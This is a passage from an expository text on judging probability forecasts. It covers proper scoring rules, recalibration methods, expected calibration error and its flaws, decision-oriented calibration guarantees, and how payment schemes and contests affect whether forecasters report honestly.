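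A more independent test concerned a wind-farm operator who sells electricity a day ahead and can face a penalty if production differs from the bid. The operator bids only when the forecast is certain enough. The table shows how closely each ranking agrees with the ranking by profit, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair of models and −1 if they disagree on every pair.

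| Measure | Median agreement | 5th to 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Log score | −0.16 | −0.47 to 0.25 |
| Squared error | 0.09 | −0.47 to 0.64 |
| Calibration error | −0.24 | −0.51 to 0.12 |
| First new measure | 0.16 | −0.16 to 0.38 |
| Second new measure | 0.16 | −0.11 to 0.42 |

The new measures have the highest median, and Schneider and colleagues describe their agreement with profit as the strongest and most stable. But a median of 0.16 means the measures ordered only about 58% of pairs correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and both ranges include zero. The result is stronger evidence against the log score and calibration error, which usually ranked the less profitable models higher, than it is for the new measures. Schneider and colleagues also report that their measures agreed reliably with profits in two studies of lending, even though some of the real costs were far from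 the assumed ones.

Defenders of the general-purpose scores can answer that the criticism of the Brier score depends on the scale used for the costs. On Ferrer and Ramos's scale, the Brier score's weight is a smooth hump in the middle, which is not pathological by any of the three criteria. The log score does fail on both scales, and on Ferrer and Ramos's it fails because its weight is uniform. But it is hard to see why a uniform weight is a fault in a benchmark that isn't meant for a particular decision, which is the situation where Ferrer and Ramos recommend strictly proper scores.

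Extreme thresholds are not always trivial either. Suppose a missed fault would cost an airline 9,999 times as much as grounding a flight needlessly, so its threshold for grounding is 1 in 10,000. If the true probability of a fault is 1 in 100,000, grounding the flight has ten times the expected loss of letting it fly. Always grounding flights would be ruinous, so the airline needs a forecaster who can tell these tiny probabilities apart.

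Openly chosen weights can be wrong too. With α = 2 and β = 10, less than 1% of the weight is on thresholds above 0.5, so the measure barely reflects decisions in which a false alarm is the worse error, such as sending someone to prison. Swapping the labels of the two outcomes could also change which model scores better, which can't happen with the Brier or log score. Schneider and colleagues acknowledge that someone could choose weights to favour a particular model. They recommend reporting several of their measures alongside the standard scores, and don't intend their measures to be used for training.

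A benchmark meant to guide decisions should specify which decisions. When those decisions are unknown, the Brier and log scores are still reasonable defaults, and a ranking that changes between them is a sign that the choice of decisions matters. Neither score can replace a direct test of how well forecasts select a fixed number of cases.

### Should a right answer always beat a wrong one?

People who train classifiers often want a score to favour models that predict the right class. In 2025 Rouhollah Ahmadian, Mehdi Ghatee and Johan Wahlström proposed a strict version of this requirement, called *superiority*, under which every forecast that gives the highest probability to the actual outcome must score better than every forecast that doesn't. With three or more outcomes, neither the Brier score nor the log score satisfies it. *Minimal Superior Penalties*, a follow-up by Ahmadian alone,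 repeats their example, which uses the summed Brier score, where lower is better. A forecast of 0.34 for the actual outcome and 0.33 for each of two others is correct and scores 0.653. A forecast of 0.49 for the actual outcome and 0.51 for another is incorrect but scores 0.520.

A fixed penalty for every wrong top choice solves this if it is large enough. With k outcomes, the worst possible score for a correct forecast is (k − 1)/k, when all the probabilities are practically equal. The best possible score for an incorrect forecast is 1/2, when the actual outcome and one other have practically half the probability each. The penalty therefore has to exceed

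(k − 1)/k − 1/2 = (k − 2)/(2k)

For the log score, the same reasoning gives ln k − ln 2, or ln(k/2). The Brier penalty must be more than 0.167 with three outcomes and more than 0.4 with ten. The 2025 paper used (k − 1)/k, which is four times this threshold for three outcomes and 2.25 times for ten. With two outcomes, no penalty is needed, apart from ties.

The penalised score is still strictly proper. The penalty is a multiple of misclassification error, which is proper, and adding a proper loss to a strictly proper one can't make a false report as good as the honest one. The penalty puts extra weight on the decision of which single outcome is most likely. With two outcomes, a penalty of 0.1 adds a lump of weight 0.2 at the threshold 0.5.

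As with any decision, the evaluator has to break ties by a rule fixed in advance, such as choosing the class listed first. If every tied outcome counted as correct, a forecaster could always avoid the penalty by giving all outcomes the same probability. For someone who believes the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the expected loss under the 2025 penalty would be 0.953 for an honest report and 0.667 for a report of 1/3 for each outcome. Counting every tie as wrong also fails, because a forecaster who believes that two outcomes are equally likely does better to favour one of them slightly.

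It is unclear whether the penalty helps anyone choose a better model. *Minimal Superior Penalties* tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10, two collections of small images with ten classes each, in four settings per collection. It trained the networks with ordinary cross-entropy and used the penalised score only to choose which saved version of each network to keep. In the four ten-class settings that were hard enough to be informative, the average F1 over classes rose from 0.633 without a penalty to 0.640 with a penalty just above the minimum, 0.648 with the 2025 penalty and 0.653 with a very large one. But the probabilities got worse, with the log score rising from 1.230 to 1.271.

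The rise in F1 could easily be chance. Across eight settings, F1 averaged 0.0036 higher with the 2025 penalty than with the minimum one, with a 95% interval from −0.0020 to 0.0092, and five comparisons were exact ties. A ninth setting, with 47 classes, showed no improvement. The experiment also had no valid control, because the mixture of the Brier score and the error rate that was supposed to lack superiority was actually a rescaled version of the penalised score. The experiment therefore can't show whether superiority had any effect beyond the extra weight on wrong answers.

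Requiring superiority is also questionable. The forecast of 0.49 gave the actual outcome much more probability than the forecast of 0.34 did, and it would have been more useful to anyone with a threshold of 0.4 for that outcome. Superiority makes sense only if the decision that matters is naming the most likely class, and in that case counting errors directly does about as well. Across the five informative settings, including the one with 47 classes, choosing the version with the fewest errors gave an average F1 of 0.7001, compared with 0.7006 when choosing by F1 itself.

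## When the stated probabilities are wrong

Suppose floods follow 30% of the evenings on which the forecaster states a probability of 0.1. The river authority warns only when the stated probability is above 0.2, which is the best rule if the forecasts are right. It therefore does nothing on those evenings and has an expected loss of 1.2 units, whereas a warning would have had an expected loss of 0.7.

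The Bayes act can't fix this, because the authority chooses it by taking the forecast as correct and considering only the losses. To correct the forecast itself, the authority can use *recalibration*, which it learns from past forecasts and outcomes without needing the losses. In this case the record shows that 0.1 should become 0.3. The authority should make that correction first and then apply its cut-off of 0.2, which leads to a warning. Undoing a known class weight also changes the probabilities, but the size of that distortion is known in advance, whereas in recalibration the authority has to estimate it.

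### Splitting the average score

Any proper loss can be split to show how much of it comes from miscalibration. Let s be the frequency of floods among the evenings that received the forecast q, and let b be the frequency over all evenings. Using the entropy function H and the divergence d from earlier,

average loss = average d(q, s) − average d(b, s) + H(b)

The first term is miscalibration, the gap between the stated probabilities and how often floods occur when those probabilities are given. The second is discrimination, which is larger when the forecasts separate evenings with different flood frequencies. The third is base uncertainty, the loss from stating the overall frequency every time.

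Suppose the forecaster says 0.1 on 80 evenings and 0.7 on the other 20. Floods occur on 24 of the 80 and 16 of the 20, so the frequencies are 0.3 and 0.8, and the overall frequency is 0.4. The table gives the split for the one-sided Brier score and the authority's own loss per evening when it warns at probabilities above 0.2.

| Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Base uncertainty | Brier score | Authority's loss |
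|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (0.1 and 0.7) | 0.034 | 0.040 | 0.240 | 0.234 | 1.00 |
| Recalibrated (0.3 and 0.8) | 0 | 0.040 | 0.240 | 0.200 | 0.60 |
| Always 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0.240 | 0.240 | 0.60 |

Recalibration removes the first term and does not change the second, provided that it maps different forecasts to different values. The original forecasts have a slightly better Brier score than a constant forecast of 0.4, but the authority does much worse with them than with the constant forecast.

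The split is harder to use on real data. If a model gives a different probability to every case, each group contains a single case, and s is always 0 or 1. The whole loss then counts as miscalibration, and discrimination looks perfect. Ferrer and Ramos therefore prefer a more practical measure they call *calibration loss*. They add a recalibration step to the model and measure how much the average score improves on data that the step was not trained on. The result depends on the recalibration method, but it measures an improvement that is achievable in practice.

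### How recalibration works

*Temperature scaling* divides the logarithm of the odds by a single number, the temperature. A temperature of 2 turns 0.9 into 0.75 and leaves 0.5 unchanged. With several classes, the method divides the logarithms of the probabilities by the temperature, exponentiates the results, and rescales them to add up to 1. Developers choose the temperature that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a set of past cases.

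Temperature scaling adjusts only one number, so it can correct forecasts that are uniformly too extreme or too cautious, but not much else. In the flood example, changing 0.1 to 0.3 takes a temperature of about 2.6, while changing 0.7 to 0.8 takes one of about 0.6. *Platt scaling* also adds a constant to the log odds, so it can correct both forecasts. Ferrer and Ramos simulated a ten-class problem in which the model assumed the wrong base rates. Temperature scaling failed to show how serious the error was, because it can't correct for base rates. A version with a separate constant for each class could correct for them.

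*Isotonic regression* assumes only that a higher forecast should never become a lower one. The usual way to compute it is the *pool-adjacent-violators* method. Sort the cases by forecast and start with each case as its own group. Whenever a group has a higher flood frequency than the next group up, merge the two, and continue until the frequencies never fall. Here is the result for six evenings:

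| Forecast | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flood | no | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
| Recalibrated forecast | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1 | 1 |

The evening with a stated probability of 0.1 flooded and the one at 0.2 stayed dry, so the correction merges them and gives both a frequency of 1/2. The evening at 0.4 also stayed dry, and its frequency of 0 is below 1/2, so it joins them and the shared frequency falls to 1/3. The result has the lowest average loss on the cases used to fit it of any correction that preserves the order of the stated probabilities, and this holds for every proper loss.

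The method can also overfit. In this example it turned 0.05 into 0 because of a single dry evening, and if a flood ever follows such a forecast, the log loss will be infinite. Ferrer and Ramos found signs of overfitting in a task where the class to be identified made up about 1% of 10,000 images. They divided each cross-entropy by that of a constant forecast equal to the base rate, so a value above 1 is worse than ignoring the image. The original model scored 0.214. A Platt-style correction tested on cases it hadn't been fitted to scored 0.199, and isotonic regression fitted to the test cases themselves scored 0.169. Some of isotonic regression's further improvement may be real, since it is more flexible, but with only about 100 images in the rarer class, much of it could be chance.

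The cases used for recalibration must also be separate from those used to train the model. Most modern models look well calibrated on their own training data, so a correction learned there would change little, even if the model is badly overconfident on new cases. The held-out cases should resemble those the model will be used on. Ferrer and Ramos note that a change in the type of data seems to harm calibration more than discrimination.

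### Expected calibration error

Machine-learning papers usually measure miscalibration with the *expected calibration error* (ECE). It sorts forecasts into bins, finds the gap between the average forecast and the frequency of the event in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin. For the original flood forecasts, the ECE is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.18.

The ECE depends heavily on how the forecasts are grouped. Suppose a forecaster says 0.5 every evening and floods follow exactly half the time, so the ECE is 0. Each forecast is then changed by a different amount, less than 0.001. If the ECE groups only identical forecasts, every evening becomes its own group, with a gap of about 0.5 between forecast and outcome, and the ECE jumps to about 0.5. The changes would affect only decisions with thresholds almost exactly at 0.5. Wide bins avoid the jump, but errors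 in opposite directions can then cancel within a bin. Narrow bins hold few cases, so chance differences look like miscalibration. In a simulation with 400 cases, Ferrer and Ramos found that binning indicated miscalibration in forecasts that were perfectly calibrated by construction.

With many classes, the usual version of ECE uses only the highest probability in each forecast. A model can score well while giving badly wrong probabilities to all the other classes, which is a serious problem if one of them is a rare disease.

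It's also difficult to tell from an ECE how much the miscalibration matters, because the ECE doesn't come with a reference value to compare it to. Ferrer and Ramos give two examples. A system for deciding whether two recordings came from the same speaker had an ECE of 8.6%, and recalibration removed 99.6% of its cross-entropy. The language model GPT-2, classifying texts as positive or negative, had an ECE of 34.8%, but recalibration removed only 62% of its cross-entropy. They conclude that the ECE failed to show how bad the speaker system was, which is true if improvement is measured in relative terms. But only 2% of the speaker comparisons were matches, so there was little base uncertainty to begin with. In absolute terms, recalibration reduced the cross-entropy by about 0.19 for the speaker system and about 0.46 for GPT-2, which ranks the two systems the same way as their ECEs do.

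### Should calibration count when judging a model?

Ferrer and Ramos argue that no calibration measure should be used to judge a finished model. Calibration is not sufficient for good probabilities, since even a constant forecast can be calibrated. They don't think it is necessary either, since a miscalibrated model may still give better probabilities than a calibrated one. They recommend using calibration measures during development, to decide whether to add a recalibration step, and then comparing models only by their average proper scores.

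Their best example compares two image classifiers on CIFAR-10. After recalibration, a small network called ResNet-20 had a normalised cross-entropy of 0.101. A much larger one, RepVGG, had a lower score of 0.092 without recalibration, even though a fifth of that came from miscalibration that could be removed. RepVGG also had lower losses on all three decision problems they tried, though on one the losses were close, at 0.309 and 0.311. Anyone who chose the calibrated model would have got worse probabilities. Recalibrating RepVGG lowered its normalised cross-entropy to 0.074.

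The opposing case concerns users who act on the stated probabilities and cannot correct them. *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two guarantees that perfect calibration gives such users, whatever their losses are. "No surprises" means that their average loss is what the forecasts led them to expect. "No regrets" means that no other rule for turning these forecasts into actions would have done better. The authority with the original flood forecasts has neither guarantee. On evenings with a forecast of 0.1, it expects to lose 0.4 units on average by doing nothing, but actually loses 1.2.

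A good average score doesn't protect users in the same way. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) constructs a forecaster who always says 0 or 1 and is right 80% of the time, for an event that happens half the time. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 of a constant forecast of 0.5. Suppose a bettor must bet for or against each event, winning or losing 0.9 if it happens and only 0.1 if it doesn't. Betting for the event is best whenever its probability is above 0.1. The bettor wins 0.30 per event on average by following the forecaster, but would win 0.40 by trusting the constant forecast and always betting for the event. The paper proves that, for every bounded proper score, a forecaster can match the constant forecast's score and still leave some user substantially worse off.

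They also prove that calibration rules this out. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, a user's average payoff per case from trusting the forecasts is at most four times the ECE below the payoff from using the constant forecast. This guarantee is modest, since the constant forecast satisfies it too.

The two sides disagree less than it seems. Ferrer and Ramos accept that there is usually no reason to tolerate miscalibration when recalibration is so easy. They also recommend grading a model by the user's own losses when those are known, which would have exposed the problem with the flood forecasts immediately. A developer who can change the model should therefore recalibrate it and then compare proper scores. The case for also publishing a calibration figure is strongest when many people with different losses will use a model that nobody can correct. Even then, the miscalibration part of a proper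 score is better than the ECE because it is in the same units as the total score. The earlier square-root limit on waste also applies to the miscalibration part of the Brier score. With costs that add up to 1, anyone who trusts the original flood forecasts instead of the recalibrated ones wastes at most √0.034, or about 0.18, and the authority wastes 0.08.

### When minimising a proper loss gives calibration

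A model that outputs the true probabilities is calibrated, but real models rarely do, and training them on a proper loss does not guarantee calibration. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows this. Many practitioners believe that it does, and the paper quotes the scikit-learn user guide, which made that claim for logistic regression.

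Their counterexample has two equally common classes and one input, x. In the first class x is spread evenly between −3 and 1, and in the second between −1 and 3. The true probability of the second class is therefore 0 when x is below −1, 0.5 between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression has to fit a smooth S-shaped curve. With unlimited data, the curve reaches 0.8 just before x = 1, where only half the cases belong to the second class, and 0.85 just after it, where all of them do. Predicting 0.5 every time would have made the model perfectly calibrated, but its cross-entropy would have been higher.

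Logistic regression goes wrong here because it cannot make a correction to its output that would still reduce the loss. Błasiok and colleagues turn this into a condition for calibration. Under a strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no function of its forecasts has a lower expected loss than the forecasts themselves. Replacing each forecast with the true frequency among the cases that received it minimises the expected loss, and this leaves the forecasts unchanged only if they were already calibrated. A decision tree can set the probability at each of its leaves freely, so minimising a proper loss should make it calibrated, at least if there is enough data to prevent overfitting.

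Neural networks can't make arbitrary corrections, so the main result allows only gentle ones. A correction adds an amount η(q) to each forecast q, and η may not change faster than q does. The *post-processing gap* is the largest reduction in expected squared error that such a correction can achieve. The *smooth calibration error* is the largest possible average of (y − q) × η(q), where η is again gentle and stays between −1 and 1. Błasiok and colleagues prove that

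(smooth calibration error)² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 × smooth calibration error

The proof needs little more than expanding a square. Adding η(q) to the forecasts reduces the expected squared error by

2 × average of (y − q)η(q) − average of η(q)²

The upper limit holds because the first average is at most the smooth calibration error and the second can't be negative. For the lower limit, if a permitted η has average β, then using β × η(q) as the correction gives a reduction of at least 2β² − β² = β². Cutting off corrected forecasts at 0 and 1 never makes the reduction smaller. For the original flood forecasts, the gap is the full miscalibration of 0.034. The smooth calibration error is 0.18, so the lower limit is 0.18² ≈ 0.032, just below the gap.

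A similar result holds for cross-entropy if the corrections apply to the log odds. Neural networks compute the log odds just before the final probability, so a few extra layers could make a gentle correction. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that a well-trained network has already made such easy improvements, which would explain why many recent networks are calibrated without any recalibration. They prove that, for an idealised kind of training that minimises squared error plus a penalty for complexity, the smooth calibration error is at most √λ if adding a gentle correction never raises the penalty by more than λ. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) gives a related guarantee for training with a penalty on large parameters.

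For ordinary training, the explanation remains a conjecture, as Błasiok and colleagues say. It would explain why image classifiers from around 2017 were poorly calibrated even though they too were trained on cross-entropy. Those networks fitted small datasets almost perfectly, so they had no easy improvements left on the training data. They still had plenty on new data, which is where the condition applies. Models trained on huge datasets have much less room for this difference between training data and new data.

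### Guarantees for many decisions at once

Full calibration becomes impractical with many classes. A model with ten classes that rounds its probabilities to the nearest tenth can make 92,378 different forecasts, and checking each one would take several cases. *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions* (Zhao, Kim and colleagues, 2021) proposes *decision calibration*, which requires only that a chosen set of decision-makers can't tell the forecast probabilities from the real ones by the losses they experience. This is the same as full calibration if the set includes every possible decision-maker, but the amount of data needed becomes manageable if the set includes only those who choose between a limited number of actions. Zhao and colleagues report that their recalibration method led to better decisions than existing methods in classifying skin lesions and ImageNet photographs. However, *On Computationally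 Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) shows that decision calibration is computationally hard even with two actions.

For yes-or-no events, Kleinberg and colleagues proposed *U-calibration*. The U-calibration error is the most that any user with bounded payoffs loses by trusting the forecasts instead of the best constant forecast. Because proper losses are averages of single-threshold losses, checking one threshold at a time gives this error to within a factor of two.

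U-calibration is weaker than calibration. *Calibration Error for Decision Making* (Hu and Wu, 2024) gives the example of a forecaster who says 1/4 on half the days, when the event never happens, and 3/4 on the other half, when it always does. No user does worse with these forecasts than with a constant 1/2, so the U-calibration error is zero. But if the event were a flood, the authority would warn every evening, and half the warnings would be false alarms.

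Hu and Wu's own measure, *calibration decision loss*, compares the forecasts with their recalibrated versions instead. It is the largest improvement in payoff that recalibration could give any user whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, it rains on 20% of the days with a forecast of 0.4 and on 80% of those with a forecast of 0.6. The ECE is 0.2, but somebody who takes an umbrella above 0.5 loses nothing, since recalibration never changes that decision. Someone with a threshold of 0.3 would take an umbrella needlessly on the 0.4 days. Over all users,

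ECE² ≤ calibration decision loss ≤ 2 × ECE

The ECE therefore limits how much any user can lose, but the largest loss to any user can be far below that limit. With an ECE of 0.01, no user loses more than 0.02, and the largest loss might be as small as 0.0001.

The difference matters in theory for forecasters who must predict a long sequence of outcomes without knowing anything about how those outcomes are determined. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed in 1998 that such forecasters can still become calibrated in the long run if they choose their forecasts partly at random. Predictable forecasts can't guarantee this, because floods could happen on exactly the days when the forecast is 0.5 or less. Hu and Wu found a method whose calibration decision loss shrinks as one over the square root of the number of days, apart from a logarithmic factor. No method can guarantee that the ECE shrinks that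 fast. These results are another reason not to treat calibration as a sign of skill, since a forecaster can achieve it without knowing anything about the weather.

These guarantees are harder to measure on real data than to define. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) explains that calibration decision loss is appealing because a low value protects every user. But Gopalan and colleagues prove that no finite sample is enough to estimate it, even roughly, for an arbitrary model. If 1,000 patients receive 1,000 different forecasts, an irregular correction might help a great deal, but no one could tell from the data whether it would. Allowing only corrections that preserve the order of the forecasts solves this problem, though allowing only gentle corrections does not. Gopalan and colleagues prove that the pool-adjacent-violators method competes with the best order-preserving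 correction for every proper loss simultaneously. This goes beyond the older result about the cases used for fitting and helps to justify a method that people have used for decades.

Schneider and colleagues object that such guarantees are of little use for ranking models. If two models are each guaranteed to cost no user more than 0.02 in loss through miscalibration, the real difference between them may be smaller than 0.02, and either model may be the better one. The models may also differ in discrimination, which none of these guarantees covers.

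### Do calibration measures reward honesty?

A forecaster does best by being honest under a proper score, but not necessarily under ECE. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities are all different and evenly spaced between 1/3 and 2/3. An honest forecaster never repeats a forecast, so each case is its own group, and the ECE averages about 0.48. A forecaster who always says 0.5 has an ECE of about 0.04 over 100 cases. A developer who picks the model with the lowest ECE can therefore choose an uninformative model over an honest one, even if no one intends to cheat.

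Hartline and colleagues show that every calibration measure known before theirs has the same problem as ECE. Replacing all the forecasts with their average never raises the error, whatever the outcomes, and often lowers it. They call a measure *truthful* if stating the true probabilities minimises its expected value. The Brier score is truthful, but it isn't a calibration measure, because it doesn't approach zero for calibrated forecasts as the number of cases grows.

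Their solution splits the forecasts into two bins at a random boundary between 0 and 1. In each bin, subtract the number of events from the sum of the forecasts and square the result. Then add the two squares, divide by the square of the number of cases, and average over all possible boundaries. If the outcomes are independent, the expected square in each bin is

(sum of q − sum of p)² + sum of p(1 − p)

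The first term is zero for an honest forecaster. The second term is the effect of chance. Its total across both bins is the same however the forecasts are divided, so the forecaster can't reduce it. The usual binned measures divide by the number of cases in each bin. This makes the chance term grow with the number of bins in use, so forecasters can score better by putting their forecasts in fewer bins.

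In the example with 100 cases, honest forecasts have an expected error of 0.00241 under the new measure, slightly less than the 0.00250 for a constant forecast of 0.5. A small difference is reasonable for a measure of calibration, since both forecasters are calibrated, but the measure would therefore be a poor way to find the more informative one. *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (2025) extends this approach to more than two outcomes. It also cites a general result by other researchers that a truthful measure never gives a more informative calibrated forecast a larger expected error than a less informative one.

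These results apply when the forecaster states all the probabilities before seeing any outcomes. If the outcomes arrive one at a time, the forecaster can misstate later probabilities to reduce the calibration error left by earlier forecasts. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) describes how. Suppose the probability of a flood is 0.5 on each of the first 100 evenings, 0 on each of the next 100 and 1 on each of the last 100. The forecaster honestly says 0.5 for the first 100, and 55 of them flood. If the forecaster then also says 0.5 on ten of the dry evenings and is honest on the rest, there are 55 floods in 110 forecasts of 0.5, and the ECE is zero. Honest forecasts on every evening would have given an ECE of 0.017.

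Gokul and colleagues prove that no measure can remove this temptation completely if it reliably separates calibrated from miscalibrated forecasts in the long run. In a simple example, the probability of a flood is 0.5 on each of many evenings, followed by equally many on which a flood is certain. Very rarely, the first half will be entirely dry. An honest forecaster's record at 0.5 then looks terrible, but the forecaster could make it look perfect by continuing to say 0.5 throughout the second half. A measure that ignores the order of the evenings must give the dishonest record a better score. A longer argument, which swaps evenings from one kind of record to the other, one at a time, covers measures that take the order into account.

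Truthfulness is even harder to achieve when a measure must also limit users' regret. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, show that no sequential measure can limit every user's regret, give small errors to correct forecasts of a fair coin, and be even roughly truthful in all circumstances. The conflict arises because decisions change abruptly at a threshold, so a tiny change in a forecast can have a large effect on the error. If some noise in the true probabilities keeps them from falling exactly on the thresholds, most of the conflict disappears, and an honest forecaster's error under Qiao and Zhao's measure is within a modest factor of the best that any strategy could achieve. Their measure compares the sum of the forecasts at or below a cut-off with the number of events on those days, using the cut-off that gives the largest discrepancy. It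 does this for random subsets of the days and averages the results.

The impossibility that Gokul and colleagues proved has limited practical effect, because a forecaster gains from misreporting only after an extremely unlikely run of outcomes. They construct measures under which an honest forecaster's expected error exceeds the minimum by a fraction that shrinks almost exponentially with the number of days. To do this, they take an existing calibration measure, subtract an allowance for chance, and add a small multiple of the Brier score.

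## What honest reporting assumes about the forecaster

A strictly proper loss does not by itself make a forecaster honest. The usual argument that it does, which Waghmare and Ziegel give, is that a rational forecaster issues whatever forecast minimises the expected penalty. Written out in full, the argument needs four premises:

1. The forecaster cares only about the expected score.
2. The reward is the score itself.
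3. The report does not affect the outcome.
4. Somebody will observe the outcome and score the forecast, whatever the outcome is.

If one of these assumptions is false, a forecaster's best report may differ from their belief. Properization can remove the reason to misreport only if the evaluator can calculate the best report from the stated probability and facts they already know.

### Risk aversion

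Suppose the river authority pays its forecaster $100 minus $100 times the one-sided Brier score. A forecaster who believes the probability of a flood is 0.3, and says so, receives $51 if a flood comes and $91 if it doesn't, or $79 on average. A forecaster who dislikes risk might accept a slightly lower average in return for a smaller gap between the two payments. For example, one who maximises the expected square root of the payment should report about 0.35. That report pays about $57 if a flood comes and $88 if it doesn't, and lowers the average by only 22 cents.

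The bias follows the formula for weighted losses. The odds of the best report are k times the odds of the belief, where k is the value of an extra dollar after a flood divided by its value after a dry day. An extra dollar is worth more to a risk-averse person when they have less money. If the report is below 1/2, a flood pays less than a dry day, so k is above 1 and the report moves up. The reverse happens above 1/2, so risk aversion pulls reports towards 1/2. A forecaster whose own shop would flood also has a reason to overstate the risk, because a higher report pays more after a flood, as insurance would.

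If the authority knows how the forecaster values money, it can change the payments to compensate. For the square-root forecaster, it would pay $100 times the square of one minus the Brier score. An honest report of 0.3 would then pay $26 if the event happens and $83 if it doesn't, and the report that minimizes the expected Brier score would also maximize the expected square root of the payment. Or the authority can properize the original payments by keeping their formula and having a clerk change 0.3 to 0.35 before applying it. Both methods require knowing the forecaster's utility function, which is the value they place on each amount of money and differs from person to person.

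### Paying in lottery tickets

A lottery avoids the need to know anyone's utility function. The forecaster can win only one fixed prize, and the score determines the chance of winning it. With the Brier score, a forecaster who reports probability q wins with chance 1 − (1 − q)² if the event happens and 1 − q² if it doesn't. However much they dislike risk, anyone who wants the prize should maximise their overall chance of winning, which is one minus the expected Brier score. In *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, Hossain and Okui (2013) run the lottery by comparing the forecaster's error with a random number and paying the prize if the error is smaller. In their experiments, reports were closer to the true probability than under the ordinary quadratic rule. Erkal, Gangadharan and Koh (2020) found the same in *Replication*, where each participant used only one of the two rules. Risk-averse participants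 distorted their reports under the quadratic rule, as the theory predicts.

The lottery does better than the quadratic rule, but it doesn't necessarily make people honest. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested this with a task in which the right answer was obvious. They told students the probability that a randomly chosen urn was red (20%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 80%) and then asked for that probability, with a prize of $8. They told everyone that an accurate report would maximise the chance of winning, but varied how much else participants knew about the payments. The table shows how often participants reported a different probability from the one they were given.

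| Information about the payments | All questions | Given probability 50% | Other given probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chances of winning for each report | 41.5% | 24.6% | 52.8% |
| The same, plus a calculator for the overall chance | 32.5% | 21.6% | 39.8% |
| No numbers | 21.7% | 23.7% | 20.3% |

Participants who saw the numbers were less honest, and their false reports tended to move towards 50%. Risk aversion doesn't explain this, since a separate measure of risk attitudes didn't predict who misreported. A more likely explanation is that honesty barely improves the chance of winning. Someone who knows that the probability is 80% has an 84% chance of winning if they say so and an 83% chance if they say 70%. Saying 70% also raises the chance of winning from 36% to 51% if the urn is blue. Some participants preferred to report 50%, which gives a 75% chance of winning whichever urn it is.

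The bias can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known experiment on gender and competition. When participants saw no numbers, men were more overconfident than women, which helped to explain why more men chose to compete. This gap in confidence disappeared when participants saw the numbers. *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirmed the pull towards the middle using the original data, so it gives no evidence about other groups of people.

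The lottery solves risk aversion in theory, but its incentive is weak and other motives easily outweigh it. Hiding the numbers worked best in the laboratory, but it requires participants to trust the experimenter, and regular forecasters would soon learn how the payments work. False reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two in another group, which saw its chances of winning only after each round. Paying people may also not always be worthwhile. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which theoretically sound payment schemes did not always produce better data than simply asking people.

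### Prizes for the best score

In a contest where only the winner gets a prize, a better score helps a forecaster only if it changes who wins. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, give the example of two forecasters, one who believes an event has a probability of 0.8 and another who believes it is 0.9. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, so they believe their chance of winning is 0.2. If the first forecaster reports 0.95 instead, they win if the event happens, which raises that chance to 0.8.

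Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest on the data-science site Kaggle to predict American college basketball results. Witkowski and colleagues recount that he modelled the other contestants' likely entries as well as the games, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Contest organisers can't remove the incentive to misreport by calculating each forecaster's best entry from their forecast, because the best entry also depends on what that forecaster expects rivals to enter. A contest also can't make honesty strictly better than every alternative unless it picks the winner partly at random, because it has only finitely many possible winners.

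Witkowski and colleagues therefore choose the winner by a weighted lottery. With n forecasters and a strictly proper loss between 0 and 1,

chance of winning = (1/n) × (1 + average loss of the others − own loss)

These chances always add up to 1. A forecaster's report affects only their own loss, so they maximise their chance of winning by minimising their expected loss. In the example, the forecaster who believes 0.8 has a 50.5% chance of winning by reporting honestly and a 49.4% chance by reporting 0.95.

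The drawback of the lottery is that with n contestants, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster among 100 contestants wins at most 2% of the time. If there are many independent events, the organisers can hold a separate lottery for each one and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. Honest reporting is still optimal if contestants also regard the events as independent, and the best forecaster becomes almost certain to win as the number of events grows.

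The number of lotteries needed can be very large, though. Suppose the probability of a flood is 0.3 every day, and one forecaster says 0.3 while another says 0.4. Comparing their total Brier scores would identify the better forecaster 95% of the time after about 230 days. The better forecaster wins each daily lottery with a probability of only 0.505, so the lotteries would take about 27,000 days to do the same.

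*Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) shows that having many questions does not ensure honest reporting in an ordinary contest when one forecaster is far ahead. Suppose the favourite in each of ten matches has a 0.8 probability of winning. The best forecaster knows this, while the rivals always say 0.5. If the best forecaster says 0.8 every time, they win the contest as long as no more than three favourites lose, which has a probability of 88%. If they say 0.65, they still win if four favourites lose, and their chance of winning the contest rises to 97%, although their expected Brier score gets worse.

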